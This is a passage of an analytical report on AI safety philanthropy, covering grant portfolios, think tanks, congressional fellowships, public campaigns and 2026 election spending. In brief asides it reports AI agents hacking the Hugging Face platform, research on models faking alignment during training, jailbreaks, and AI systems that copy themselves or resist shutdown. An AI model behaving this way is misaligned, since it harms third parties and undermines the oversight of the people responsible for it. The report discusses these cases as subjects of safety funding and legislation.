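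Governance grants grew quickly after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, as Campos and Schiff describe. In 2025, technical research grew fastest among the categories that can be measured. Its share of the money for technical safety, security and field-building rose from 27 percent to 45 percent, and it accounted for about three-fifths of the increase in that money. Coefficient publishes no yearly total for governance, but governance grants would have had to more than triple in 2025 to keep pace with technical research.

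Chief executive Alexander Berger explains the jump by saying that as AI systems became more capable, researchers could run more useful experiments on them. By early 2025, he says, the field had promising lines of research but lacked money and people. His argument is about tractability, and it would hold even if technical research had not become more neglected.

### Sorting the grants

Manifund's grant database, Trace, tags each grant by cause. But Manifund (2026) warns that AI assigned most of the tags and that they may be wrong, so sorting a smaller number of grants by hand is safer.

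Each grant below counts in full toward one category, based on what the money directly pays for. Grants recorded only as general support go in the category of the recipient's main work. Training, fellowships and competitions count as field-building, whatever their subject. Measuring and forecasting AI is a separate category, because benchmarks and forecasts neither fix models nor make policy. A grant counts as labor and distribution if it pays for work on jobs, wages, taxes or ownership. It counts as democratic control if its stated purpose is to give the public or its representatives more binding power over AI.

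The rule can be applied to two groups of grants. The first is a run of 25 AI grants that Open Philanthropy listed around February 2025. One has no published amount, and the other 24 total $27.9 million. The second group consists of seven much larger grants from 2025 and 2026:

| Recipient | Amount | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160m | Technical research |
| Redwood Research | Over $70m for two years | Technical research |
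| Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress | $68m for three years | Measuring and forecasting |
| FAR.AI | $28.7m for three years | Technical research |
| BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses | $25.6m for three years | Field-building |
| MATS | $23.6m for two years | Field-building |
| Tsimerman's institute | $10m | Field-building |

The results differ so much that neither group can stand for the whole portfolio:

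| Purpose | 25 grants, early 2025 | Share | Seven large grants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | $3.9m | 14% | $258.7m | 67% |
| Security | $0.6m | 2% | $0 | 0% |
| Field-building | $1.7m | 6% | $59.2m | 15% |
| Measuring and forecasting | $8.5m | 31% | $68.0m | 18% |
| Governance and policy | $10.3m | 37% | $0 | 0% |
| Advocacy | $2.9m | 10% | $0 | 0% |
| Labor and distribution | $0 | 0% | $0 | 0% |
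| Democratic control | $0 | 0% | $0 | 0% |

The early list underrepresents technical research because Open Philanthropy was still taking applications for its big technical call until April 2025. The sample of seven large grants underrepresents governance. Four come from the September post, whose spending totals don't mention governance, and the other three happen to be well documented, so a large policy grant could easily be missing.

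Dollar shares also partly reflect how expensive each kind of work is. Coefficient encourages its grantees to budget for more computing power and for salaries competitive with those at AI companies, where Berger says safety staff could earn millions of dollars a year. A group that writes policy papers needs much less money. By number of grants, the early list has six each for technical research, field-building and measurement, four for governance, two for advocacy and one for security.

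### Borderline grants

Open Philanthropy gave $461,069 to Training for Good for its operating costs and a fellowship in European technology policy. The grant counts as field-building here because it pays to train people. Someone who cares more about where the fellows end up could count it as governance, which would raise governance from 37 to 38 percent of the early list and lower field-building from 6 to 4 percent.

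FAR.AI's grant is harder to classify. The grant record, as copied by Longterm Wiki (2026), has "AI Safety Research and Field-building" in its title but lists a larger technical research team as the first use of the money. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the organization's announcement, also lists technical research first among four areas of expansion. Counting the whole grant as field-building would lower technical research's share of the seven large grants from 67 to 60 percent. Counting MATS and Tsimerman's institute as technical research, because their trainees and recruits will do that work, would instead raise the share to 76 percent. Technical research gets most of the money under any of these classifications.

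Epoch's grant and one to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) are more relevant to the charge. MIT received $3.6 million for research on "AI Trends and Impacts", and effects on jobs would be an obvious subject. If the whole grant counted as labor research, labor and distribution would rise from nothing to 13 percent of the early list. Epoch is using part of its $68 million to add programs on the economics of AI. Both grants could produce facts that unions and tax officials would want. But finding out who loses from AI is different from helping them bargain or compensating them, so neither grant would satisfy critics who want the donors to fund redistribution.

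The zero for democratic control depends even more on the sorting rule. Open Philanthropy gave $240,597 to the Institute for Security and Technology for work on controlling exports of AI chips. Export controls are binding rules that an elected government imposes on companies, so a defender could count this grant as support for democratic control. By the same reasoning, every grant meant to produce binding law might qualify. Governance and advocacy make up 47 percent of the early list, so the share for democratic control could be anywhere from zero to nearly half.

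The two sides disagree here about what democracy requires. If it requires only that elected officials make the final decision, expert advice can strengthen democratic control by helping them write rules that work. The critics also ask who decides what those officials hear about. By that standard, a chip-control proposal from experts paid by a billionaire doesn't give the public more say, even if the legislature passes it. The two grants for advocacy on global catastrophic risks, to Global Shield and Good Ancestors Policy, are no easier to judge, because their titles don't specify whether the audience is voters or officials.

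### What applicants could ask for

Grants depend partly on who happens to apply, but a call for proposals describes what the funder wanted beforehand. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical safety research offered about $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. It listed 21 research areas in five groups:

- attacking AI systems to find failures, and developing better defenses (five areas)
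- studying sophisticated misbehavior, such as a model that pretends to share its developers' aims during training (five areas)
- understanding what happens inside models and using that to monitor or steer them (seven areas)
- developing theory that could predict how a model will behave (two areas)
- thinking more clearly about the risks, and finding new ways to align AI far beyond human ability (two areas)

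The call does not mention labor, taxation or public ownership. The staff did write that AI might automate most of the tasks knowledge workers do today within a few years. They concluded that such systems would have to remain under human control, but did not discuss the workers' future.

A defender can fairly reply that nobody should expect tax policy in a call for computer science. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, is a better test. It covered six subjects:

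- technical tools for governance, such as model tests and ways to secure a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned
- government policy
- policies that frontier AI companies could adopt or that governments could impose on them
- international agreements
- law
- analysis of how AI may develop and what threats it may bring

Labor, taxation and public ownership are missing here as well. The closest subject is antitrust, which the staff named alongside liability as a legal issue worth exploring. They would consider exceptional proposals on other subjects, but only if the work could reduce catastrophic risks from AI. A union would therefore have been ineligible for a grant to bargain over scheduling software, but it might have been eligible for one to protect engineers who refuse to release a dangerous model.

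The selection criteria also favored experts. Anyone could apply, but for research grants the staff generally preferred people who had a record of high-quality work and were based at an institution such as a think tank or an academic lab. They discouraged proposals for new organizations with broad aims. They also said that familiarity with Coefficient's general perspective on AI would probably help applicants, though they expected many strong applicants to disagree with it. A membership organization with a broad program and no research staff would have been at a disadvantage, even if it accepted the focus on catastrophe.

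The other ways to get AI funding from Coefficient have a similar focus. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026), a notice to the university's scientists, describes a program that helps people start working on the risks of transformative AI. In September 2026 Coefficient started Project Tailwind, which seeks founders of new AI safety organizations and can provide from $200,000 to more than $200 million. According to Manifund, Coefficient automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI.

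Labor and taxes do appear in a call from a different part of the organization. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on health and wellbeing, the $10 million to $30 million program mentioned earlier, goes further toward redistribution than a short summary of it suggests. The staff point out that AI could bring explosive growth whose gains might not be widely shared. Their examples of projects include:

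- tracking what AI does to income, hours and employment in outsourcing and content moderation
- designing taxes for countries where AI shrinks the income from taxing wages
- helping a government redesign its cash transfers to withstand disruption in the job market
- helping regulators oversee gig platforms and automated hiring

Most of these examples concern poorer countries, although rich ones are eligible. The tax research would cover digital services taxes, which usually fall on large internet companies such as Meta, Facebook's parent. If Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, still owns Meta shares, such a tax could cost him money, though only a little. The suggested grant is at most $1 million, but the offer to fund this research is evidence against the idea that Coefficient refuses to consider redistribution at all. The staff deliberately kept the call separate from the AI fund, which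 deals with catastrophes, so someone who looks only at AI safety grants will miss it. Even if it were counted, the call is too small to change the overall pattern.

### Who sets the priorities

When Coefficient closed the governance call, it said it expected its governance giving to keep growing in 2026, with staff spending more time looking for gaps themselves and less on that call. This gives staff more influence over what the field does, because outsiders with unexpected ideas have fewer ways to propose them.

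Berger warns against funders who think they have all the answers and treat grantees "almost like subcontractors", and he values openness to what grantees know about their own work. But he also wants his staff to take responsibility for whole problems and to help create organizations that don't yet exist. Coefficient has recently moved further toward this second aim. Its largest AI safety grant ever went to Resolution, a new organization, and most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

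Coefficient also makes decisions faster than it used to. A typical grant now needs the approval of one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Coefficient approved the $10 million for Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation. If advanced AI is a few years away, slow committee decisions could do harm. But Reich and Saunders-Hastings worry about private power over public questions, and their worry applies more strongly when a few people can commit large sums quickly.

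### Which explanation fits

Neither AI call invited work on ownership or taxes, which fits the prediction from self-interest. Technical grants more than tripled even though AI companies do much of this research themselves, which also fits the prediction.

The evidence is mixed on whether funding moved toward work that companies won't fund, as the neglectedness explanation predicted. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and one wouldn't want OpenAI alone to pay for such an inquiry. But AI companies also study many of the subjects in the technical call, including jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and the inner workings of models. Berger's point about tractability can justify funding these subjects anyway, since the formula counts progress as well as neglect. But it could also have justified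 a cut if progress had been slow, so the growth in technical grants is weak evidence for his explanation.

The portfolio also fits the explanation from outlook, and more closely. Coefficient judges technical research, governance work and new organizations by whether they will reduce the risk of catastrophe. This test excludes workplace bargaining, but it also excludes plenty of AI policy that would cost a rich donor nothing, such as better rules for AI in schools. It allows funding for work on liability and mandatory audits, which could be expensive for AI companies. A donor who only wanted to protect the industry would choose a different test, though a donor whose wealth lay outside it might be comfortable with this one.

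Staff knowledge probably also affects which grants get made. In the technical call, the staff wrote that their list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and was not a ranking of what mattered most. A shortage of staff makes this bias harder to correct. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, estimates that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year. Someone with that much to give away and little time will find it easier to expand a research lab they already understand than to learn which worker organizations are effective. This would produce the same gaps even if no donor had anything to lose from filling them.

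A list of successful grants can't show whether Coefficient's choices reflect its outlook or a donor's wish to protect wealth and control, because it leaves out the proposals that Coefficient turned down. The best test would be a strong application to reduce catastrophic risk by changing who owns or controls AI, such as through public ownership of the largest data centers. A funder guided only by its outlook would give that application a fair chance, while a donor protecting wealth and control would want to refuse it. Coefficient doesn't publish a list of rejected applications, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has submitted such a proposal.

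## Think tanks, fellowships and the national-security case for AI policy

Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, founded a security think tank at Georgetown University, gave $46 million to the RAND Corporation and started a fellowship that pays AI specialists to work in Congress and federal agencies. Politico's Brendan Bordelon described this network in October 2023 in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Much of the network's work treats AI as a national-security issue, which makes some remedies seem natural and others irrelevant.

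### Georgetown and RAND

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency. Other founding members had worked for the CIA, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, and one came from Open Philanthropy.

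Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* gives the grantmakers' reasons for funding CSET, a security think tank. They expected governments to act on AI more often and wanted officials to have good advice when they did. They also thought security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which does not prevent accidents and can feed an arms race, so the grant was partly meant to make those officials more cautious. They worried that CSET might bring on regulation too early. A critic could read that worry as a wish to protect the industry, but by 2023 people at organizations with the same funder were proposing licenses for AI developers.

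Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million that August, which brought its total to about $102 million. The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, and Bordelon both put the August grant at $42 million, without explaining the difference. The money was supposed to last through 2025. CSET has had other donors, including the Hewlett Foundation, whose *Georgetown University* grant record lists $3 million over three years from 2022 for work on AI and cybersecurity. But in 2023 CSET still called Open Philanthropy its largest donor.

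The grantmakers had written that they would have to reconsider their support if Matheny left. He moved to the White House in 2021, and they renewed the grant anyway. When he later became president of RAND, a research organization that has long advised the US government, they began giving there too. Records from Open Philanthropy and from Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* let one add up the gifts:

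| Date | Amount | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5m | Technology policy training and a research fund |
| May 2023 | $14m | Biosecurity |
| October 2023 | $10.5m | Emerging technology |
| April 2024 | $2.5m | The same training program and research fund |
| July 2024 | $5m | Several initiatives |
| August 2024 | $6m | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5m | Training, research, RAND's graduate school and a center for China studies |

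Bordelon reported $10 million for the biosecurity gift, which Open Philanthropy lists at $14 million. The total without that gift is $32 million. Matheny could spend every gift at his discretion. This supports RAND's statement that funders don't influence its findings, because Open Philanthropy did not pick the projects. However, it chose Matheny to make those decisions, and cited his record in intelligence, at CSET and in the White House as a reason.

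### The Horizon fellowships

In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for fellowships run by Remco Zwetsloot, who had helped launch CSET. The program became a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Zwetsloot explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that fellows get about ten weeks of part-time training and then talk to offices that might want them. If a fellow and an office agree, Horizon pays the fellow for one or two years. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year and recent graduates $70,000.

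Bordelon counted more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington that autumn. In a job advertisement in early 2026, the Horizon Institute for Public Service reported more than 80 placements since 2022 and said it was training another 35 fellows, its largest group yet. TechCongress, an older program that also places technologists in Congress, put 15 fellows there in 2026, according to its *Where They're Serving*.

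Horizon fellows have worked in the White House, in both houses of Congress and in the departments of State, Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security and Health. Others went to think tanks, including Brookings, the Carnegie Endowment and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Not all fellows work on catastrophic risk. One helped run a government program that gave out free COVID tests and masks, and others have studied how to audit AI tools for equity.

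Neither Horizon nor Open Philanthropy would tell Bordelon how much of Horizon's budget the foundation was paying. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, shows that Horizon received $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable the following year, in 2024. Both hold charitable accounts for other people, so the filings don't show who decided to give the money.

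### What Politico documented and what it inferred

Bordelon found that Horizon fellows worked for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the Senate majority leader's three main allies on AI legislation. Another fellow came straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing AI companies. Fellows also worked for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee.

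The article also described ties to AI companies. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had led an investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana. Matheny had just joined a trust that helps govern Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended several of the RAND gifts, sat on Anthropic's board, though Open Philanthropy said he had no financial interest in the company.

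Bordelon's best evidence of an attempt to change policy is an email from Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist. In April 2023, the month of the first gift to RAND, Alstott emailed a licensing plan meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. He wrote that he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staffers. He also wrote that it was not a RAND report and that recipients should keep it off the public internet. RAND said he wanted it kept private because it wasn't finished.

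The larger conclusions rest on critics' judgment. Deborah Raji of Berkeley and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University feared the network would draw Congress's attention away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on subjects in which their funder has a stake. But Bordelon names no provision that a fellow wrote or removed. Young's office said its fellow did little AI work, Heinrich's said senior aides supervised its fellow, and Blumenthal's would not say whether its fellow was working on licensing.

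Zwetsloot answered that Horizon pursues no policy goals, doesn't screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk and doesn't steer them to particular offices. But Bordelon found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that sought candidates "who share Open Philanthropy’s interests in global catastrophic risks". It also welcomed ideological diversity, but recruitment for the first group was less neutral than Horizon's description suggests.

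The sharpest dispute was over who gains from licensing. Raji said only a few companies could cope with a licensing system, so it would entrench them. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, replied that such rules would burden the largest developers and spare smaller ones. Both may be right. A license required only for the most powerful models would cost OpenAI and Anthropic money immediately, but it would not affect a start-up until it wanted to compete with them, when the license would become a barrier.

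However, profit is a poor explanation for the network's support for licensing. Altman favored licenses, but Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, whose co-founder Jack Clark opposed them. Moskovitz also promised to put any returns from that investment back into philanthropy.

The article is weaker evidence for the charge about redistribution than its fame suggests. The critics in it wanted Congress to deal with monopoly and the harms that AI ethics researchers study. They said almost nothing about wages, taxes or public ownership, so their evidence can't show that donors pushed those subjects aside. The headline also soon became outdated. By 2024 Meta, the source of Moskovitz's fortune, was lobbying against strict rules for advanced models, as were IBM, Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Representative Ted Lieu, who had once said that such models frightened him, now wanted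 to hear about a specific threat before legislating.

Some of the same complaints also come from the right. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeats Stretton's objection and adds that Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board.

### How a security framing narrows the remedies

A security analyst usually starts with an event to prevent, asks what makes the event possible and then looks for a way to block it. Applied to AI, this leads to a short list of tools:

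| Feared event | What makes it possible | Natural remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A rival state builds stronger military AI | Advanced chips | Export controls |
| A spy steals a company's best model | Access to the model's weights | Better security at AI companies |
| A terrorist gets help with a biological weapon | A model that gives dangerous answers | Testing for weapons risk |
| An AI system acts against its operators | Nobody notices or can stop it | Incident reports and off-switches |

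Raising wages, breaking up an AI company or giving citizens shares in it doesn't stop spies from copying its files, so a security analyst can leave out these remedies without being hostile to them. Market concentration can even seem convenient, because three AI companies are easier to guard than thirty.

The national-security framing also influences whom the government consults. On export controls, the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies want advice from people who know about chips or weapons. A union that could explain how an AI scheduling system affects nurses has little to offer in that discussion. Experts chosen for their knowledge of security are unlikely to put wages back on the agenda.

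Strict export controls on AI chips address worries about China by limiting who can buy the chips. People worried about inequality are concerned with who owns the data centers and collects the income, which can stay the same with or without those controls.

Labor can enter the discussion as a matter of skilled-worker supply or of security. At CSET, Zwetsloot ran a team that studied the AI workforce. Its guiding question was how to get more of the engineers and scientists the United States needed to lead in AI, rather than what happens to people whom AI replaces. In a $275,000 grant to CSET in 2024, the Hewlett Foundation listed the future of work among the areas in which AI affects security.

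#### Two bills as a test

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has sponsored some of the main AI security bills in the House. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, describes two. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require frontier AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, and the Kill Switch Act would require leading AI companies to keep the ability to shut down or slow their models. Moran has also co-sponsored three export control bills that Congress might attach to the annual defense bill.

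These rules are binding, so they go beyond technical research, but the duties they impose match the table above almost exactly. The duties Irwin describes don't make companies disclose how many jobs their systems replace, though a reporting law could. Nor do they give regulators or employees a right to demand a shutdown, which a law on off-switches could do. They also leave pay, profits, market share and ownership unchanged.

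A bill about security breaches can't fairly be expected to fix wages, so a legislator's whole AI agenda is a better test. Moran's is informative because he sits on Ways and Means, the House committee that handles taxes, and is better placed than most members to propose a tax on AI profits. Yet the AI bills that Irwin lists are all about security. The national-security framing probably isn't the main reason, since a Texas Republican would be unlikely to propose such a tax anyway. Irwin's account also doesn't connect the bills to a donor-funded fellow. Lobbyists credit Moran with quietly nudging other Republicans toward AI safety, but he rejects that description and says that lawmakers decide their policies for themselves.

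### Other reasons for the focus on security

Moran's case points to the simplest alternative explanation, that security is one of the few subjects on which the two parties can work together. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of House members asked their leaders to act on AI "before true catastrophes occur", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). The same coalition seems very unlikely to support a wealth tax. A donor who had no view on inequality and just wanted some AI law to pass would have reason to fund security experts.

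Some of the dangers have also become much less speculative. About a month after Moran introduced his reporting bill, OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked into Hugging Face. Irwin writes that no other bill would have forced OpenAI to disclose the attack. In 2023, Bordelon's critics dismissed warnings about future AI as science fiction. The attack makes that position harder to hold, but it doesn't show that the critics' own concerns deserved less attention.

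Open Philanthropy found people who already held views it liked and gave them staff, offices and time. Matheny had worked on dangerous technologies in government before CSET existed. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, made the argument that superiority is not the same as safety, and Open Philanthropy paid only for outreach about his report. The grantees therefore didn't sell their opinions. But a different donor could have found equally sincere experts on labor law and made them prominent too with a hundred million dollars.

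### Does the framing speed up the race?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, has argued since 2023 that large technology companies use talk of an arms race with China to resist antitrust action and other regulation. If so, the security framing not only leaves out market power but also gives companies an argument against addressing it, because breaking up an American company can be presented as helping China.

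The same argument can also be used against safety rules. In September 2026 President Trump played down the need for checks on AI and said he did not want to give up America's edge over China, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that once American primacy counts as a security need, the administration can call any slowdown dangerous.

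People who fear losing control of AI make a related objection. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued in 2024 that a race with China would be suicidal because nobody knows how to control the system the winner would build. Open Philanthropy's grantmakers expressed a milder version of this worry when they funded CSET in 2019.

Defenders of export controls can answer that a larger American lead gives American companies time to be careful. A company two years ahead can delay a release for six months of testing, which a company two weeks ahead may feel it can't do. The disagreement is over whether the leader would use the time that way. If it would, export controls make everyone safer. If it tries to extend its lead instead, the controls give China another reason to build its own chips and make an agreement to slow down harder to reach. Trump's remarks suggest that his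 administration would rather extend the lead, but it's unclear what companies or a later government would do.

### Washington in late 2026

After months of resisting federal oversight of AI, the administration adopted an executive order and a national security memorandum on it in early June 2026 (Fedasiuk and Parcover, 2026, *Trump’s New AI Policies*). In October the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, took over the White House's AI portfolio. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the job includes leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. An intelligence chief therefore now helps lead White House decisions on AI's economic effects.

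The government's own testing center, a Commerce Department body now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has also moved closer to the White House. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House recently had the center's officials report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. Anyone who hoped security arguments would produce neutral public testing has reason to worry.

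The donors are not responsible for all of it. Fortune reported in November 2025 that David Sacks, while advising Trump on AI, had accused the network around Moskovitz of manufacturing public distrust of the technology. An administration that takes this view is not following the network's advice on regulation, even when it uses the language of security.

The institutions have still kept working with the government. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) advertised places for 2027 in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks. According to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026), Horizon also runs a Career Accelerator that offers mentoring, introductions to hiring managers and up to $100,000 per participant for career development.

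The think tanks' subjects have changed less than the politics. RAND used part of its May 2025 gift for the China center, and Hewlett described CSET's subjects in its 2024 grant as including military AI, cybersecurity, biotechnology and competition between states. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a donor-funded think tank, wrote that during 2025 policymakers had turned toward innovation, infrastructure and the spread of AI, while Chinese models drove urgent debate about competition. A group that wants officials to listen has an incentive to take up the same subjects, whatever its donors prefer.

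Congress still has few AI experts of its own. Irwin found no House member with a personal staffer who works only on AI, and Moran plans to hire the first. Zwetsloot has said he hopes the government will one day employ such experts permanently, making fellowships like Horizon's unnecessary. One way to do that is to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Will (2026) reports in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* that members of both parties introduced a bill to do this in autumn 2026. A public office would meet much of Saunders-Hastings's objection to legislators who depend on a donor's experts, but its advice would still focus on China if that was what members of Congress mainly asked about.

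## Public campaigns and election spending

Some AI safety donors fund advertising, open letters, protests and election campaigns to reach the public directly. Of all their giving, this spending looks least like elite policy work, because it is meant to make voters care enough that politicians have to respond.

The Future of Life Institute has run several such campaigns. Buterin's 2021 gift of cryptocurrency, valued at about $665 million, gave it enough money to run them without asking other funders. In October 2025 it organized a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI vastly more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry and Meghan, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).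 In February 2026 the institute started Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, put the campaign's budget at up to $8 million, more than the total grants Manifund counts for the institute in 2025.

The institute also pays people who already have an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that the institute has funded 30 media projects on AI safety and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. Campaigners can reach far more people this way than through their own channels. A single video that ControlAI, a British AI safety nonprofit, paid an established creator to make drew 1.6 million views, while all the videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 in 2025 and 2026.

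Protest is a much smaller part of the field. The institute has given grants to protest groups such as PauseAI, whose US founder spoke at a rally outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. The rally drew between a few dozen and a couple hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

For years, people in the field deliberately avoided publicity because they feared it would start a race to build superintelligence. Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller on the subject did help inspire the founding of OpenAI. This reason for preferring experts has nothing to do with protecting anyone's wealth, but the approach also left the public out of a decision about its own future.

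### What the Pro-Human declaration asks for

The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is its broadest attempt at a coalition. Religious groups, unions, conservatives and progressives drafted the text in workshops and met in New Orleans in January 2026 to ratify it. Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security advisor, endorsed it. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, also endorsed it.

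The declaration has 33 principles under five headings:

| Heading | What the signatories want | Principles on work, ownership or democratic control |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | Human control; power to override AI; no race to superintelligence; off-switches; no AI that copies itself or resists shutdown; independent oversight; honesty about what systems can do | No superintelligence without strong public support |
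| Avoiding concentration of power | No AI monopolies; shared prosperity; no bailouts or exemptions for AI companies; products of real value; democratic support for major transitions; no irreversible changes to society | The first three, and democratic support for AI's role in changing work and civic life |
| Protecting the human experience | Protection of family and community ties; protection of children from exploitation; no stunting of their growth; safety tests for chatbots; labels on AI content; no AI posing as human; no addictive design | None |
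| Human agency and liberty | No legal personhood for AI; trustworthy systems; civil liberties; rights over personal data; privacy of mental states; AI that strengthens its users' abilities | None |
| Responsibility of AI companies | No using AI to escape liability; liability for developers; criminal penalties for some executives; independent safety standards; no undue company influence over the rules; explanations of failures; professional duties for AI in fields such as law and medicine | No undue company influence over the rules |

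Six of the 33 principles concern work, ownership or democratic control, which is more than Coefficient's two AI calls offered on these subjects. The institute has also funded research on concentrated power, and in 2015 it made a few grants on AI's economic effects.

But the economic principles are much vaguer than the safety ones. The signatories want executives to face possible prison time if their systems cause a catastrophe, and want chatbots tested before release, as drugs are. They ask only that prosperity be shared "broadly", without choosing between taxes, public ownership and bargaining rights. The principle on democratic support doesn't specify whether a vote in Congress would be enough. Project Liberty Institute, one of the signatories, noted that the means of keeping AI markets competitive still needed more detail.

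The vagueness probably allowed Bannon and the teachers' union to sign the same document. It also lets a donor endorse all 33 principles and still oppose every specific tax. The ban on superintelligence and the liability rules, however, would cost AI companies a great deal even as written.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

In its $34 million 2025 round, Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $29 million, or 86 percent, to organizations working on AI and $2.6 million to biosecurity. Most of the rest went to various causes including fertility, longevity and mathematics. Because some recipients work on more than one cause, the AI figure could be anywhere from $28 million to $31 million. It includes policy and advocacy as well as technical research.

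Tallinn's stated priorities are a better guide to what he wants from politics. Two of them, liability laws and off-switches, are also in the declaration. None of his priorities would change who owns AI or who profits from it. The veto committees he wants would give the public control only if the public chose their members.

Tallinn's finances make these priorities more informative, because the priorities may conflict with his own interests. He was an early investor in Anthropic, so if he has kept his stake, a speed limit on frontier AI companies would reduce its value. Buterin's fortune is in cryptocurrency, which AI rules hardly affect.

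### Who paid for the 2026 midterms

The largest sums for reaching voters went into the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026. In mid-October, Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on races in both parties. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, an advocacy group's guide, counts $44.4 million spent on the AI safety side by November 6 and $27.9 million on the AI industry's side. Gage's figures cover only super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Curi's earlier figure is probably higher because it also includes donations by individual AI researchers.

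In another tally, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the two sides' combined spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. This is less than 1 percent of the more than $11 billion in political advertising reported for the midterms in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026).

The main super PAC on the industry's side is Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws. Its chief opponent is Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants stronger safeguards and funds three super PACs of its own. A third organization, Guardrails Alliance, started in June as a $5 million super PAC backed by tech workers and unions (Constantin 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*).

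Company money and donor money are easy to confuse here:

| Who gave | To whom | Amount | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40m | Company |
| Donors it need not name | Public First Action | Over $60m by June 30 | Unknown |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Public First's network | $1m | Personal |
| Anthropic employees | AnthroPAC | Up to $5,000 each a year | Personal |
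| Tech workers, teachers' unions and others | Guardrails Alliance | $11.7m by October | Personal and union |
| Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $75m to $125m | Investors and an executive |

Koltai puts Leading the Future's funding at $125 million, while Gage names gifts of $25 million each from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and the Brockmans, which total $75 million. The group had spent about $52 million as of its latest filings and ended the campaign with a little over $20 million, which fits the smaller figure better.

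Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) gives the group's own total as of the end of June. Subtracting the $20 million that Anthropic had contributed by then leaves the $60 million from unnamed donors. AnthroPAC, by contrast, is an ordinary political action committee that can give directly to candidates from both parties and is funded by employees' voluntary contributions, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

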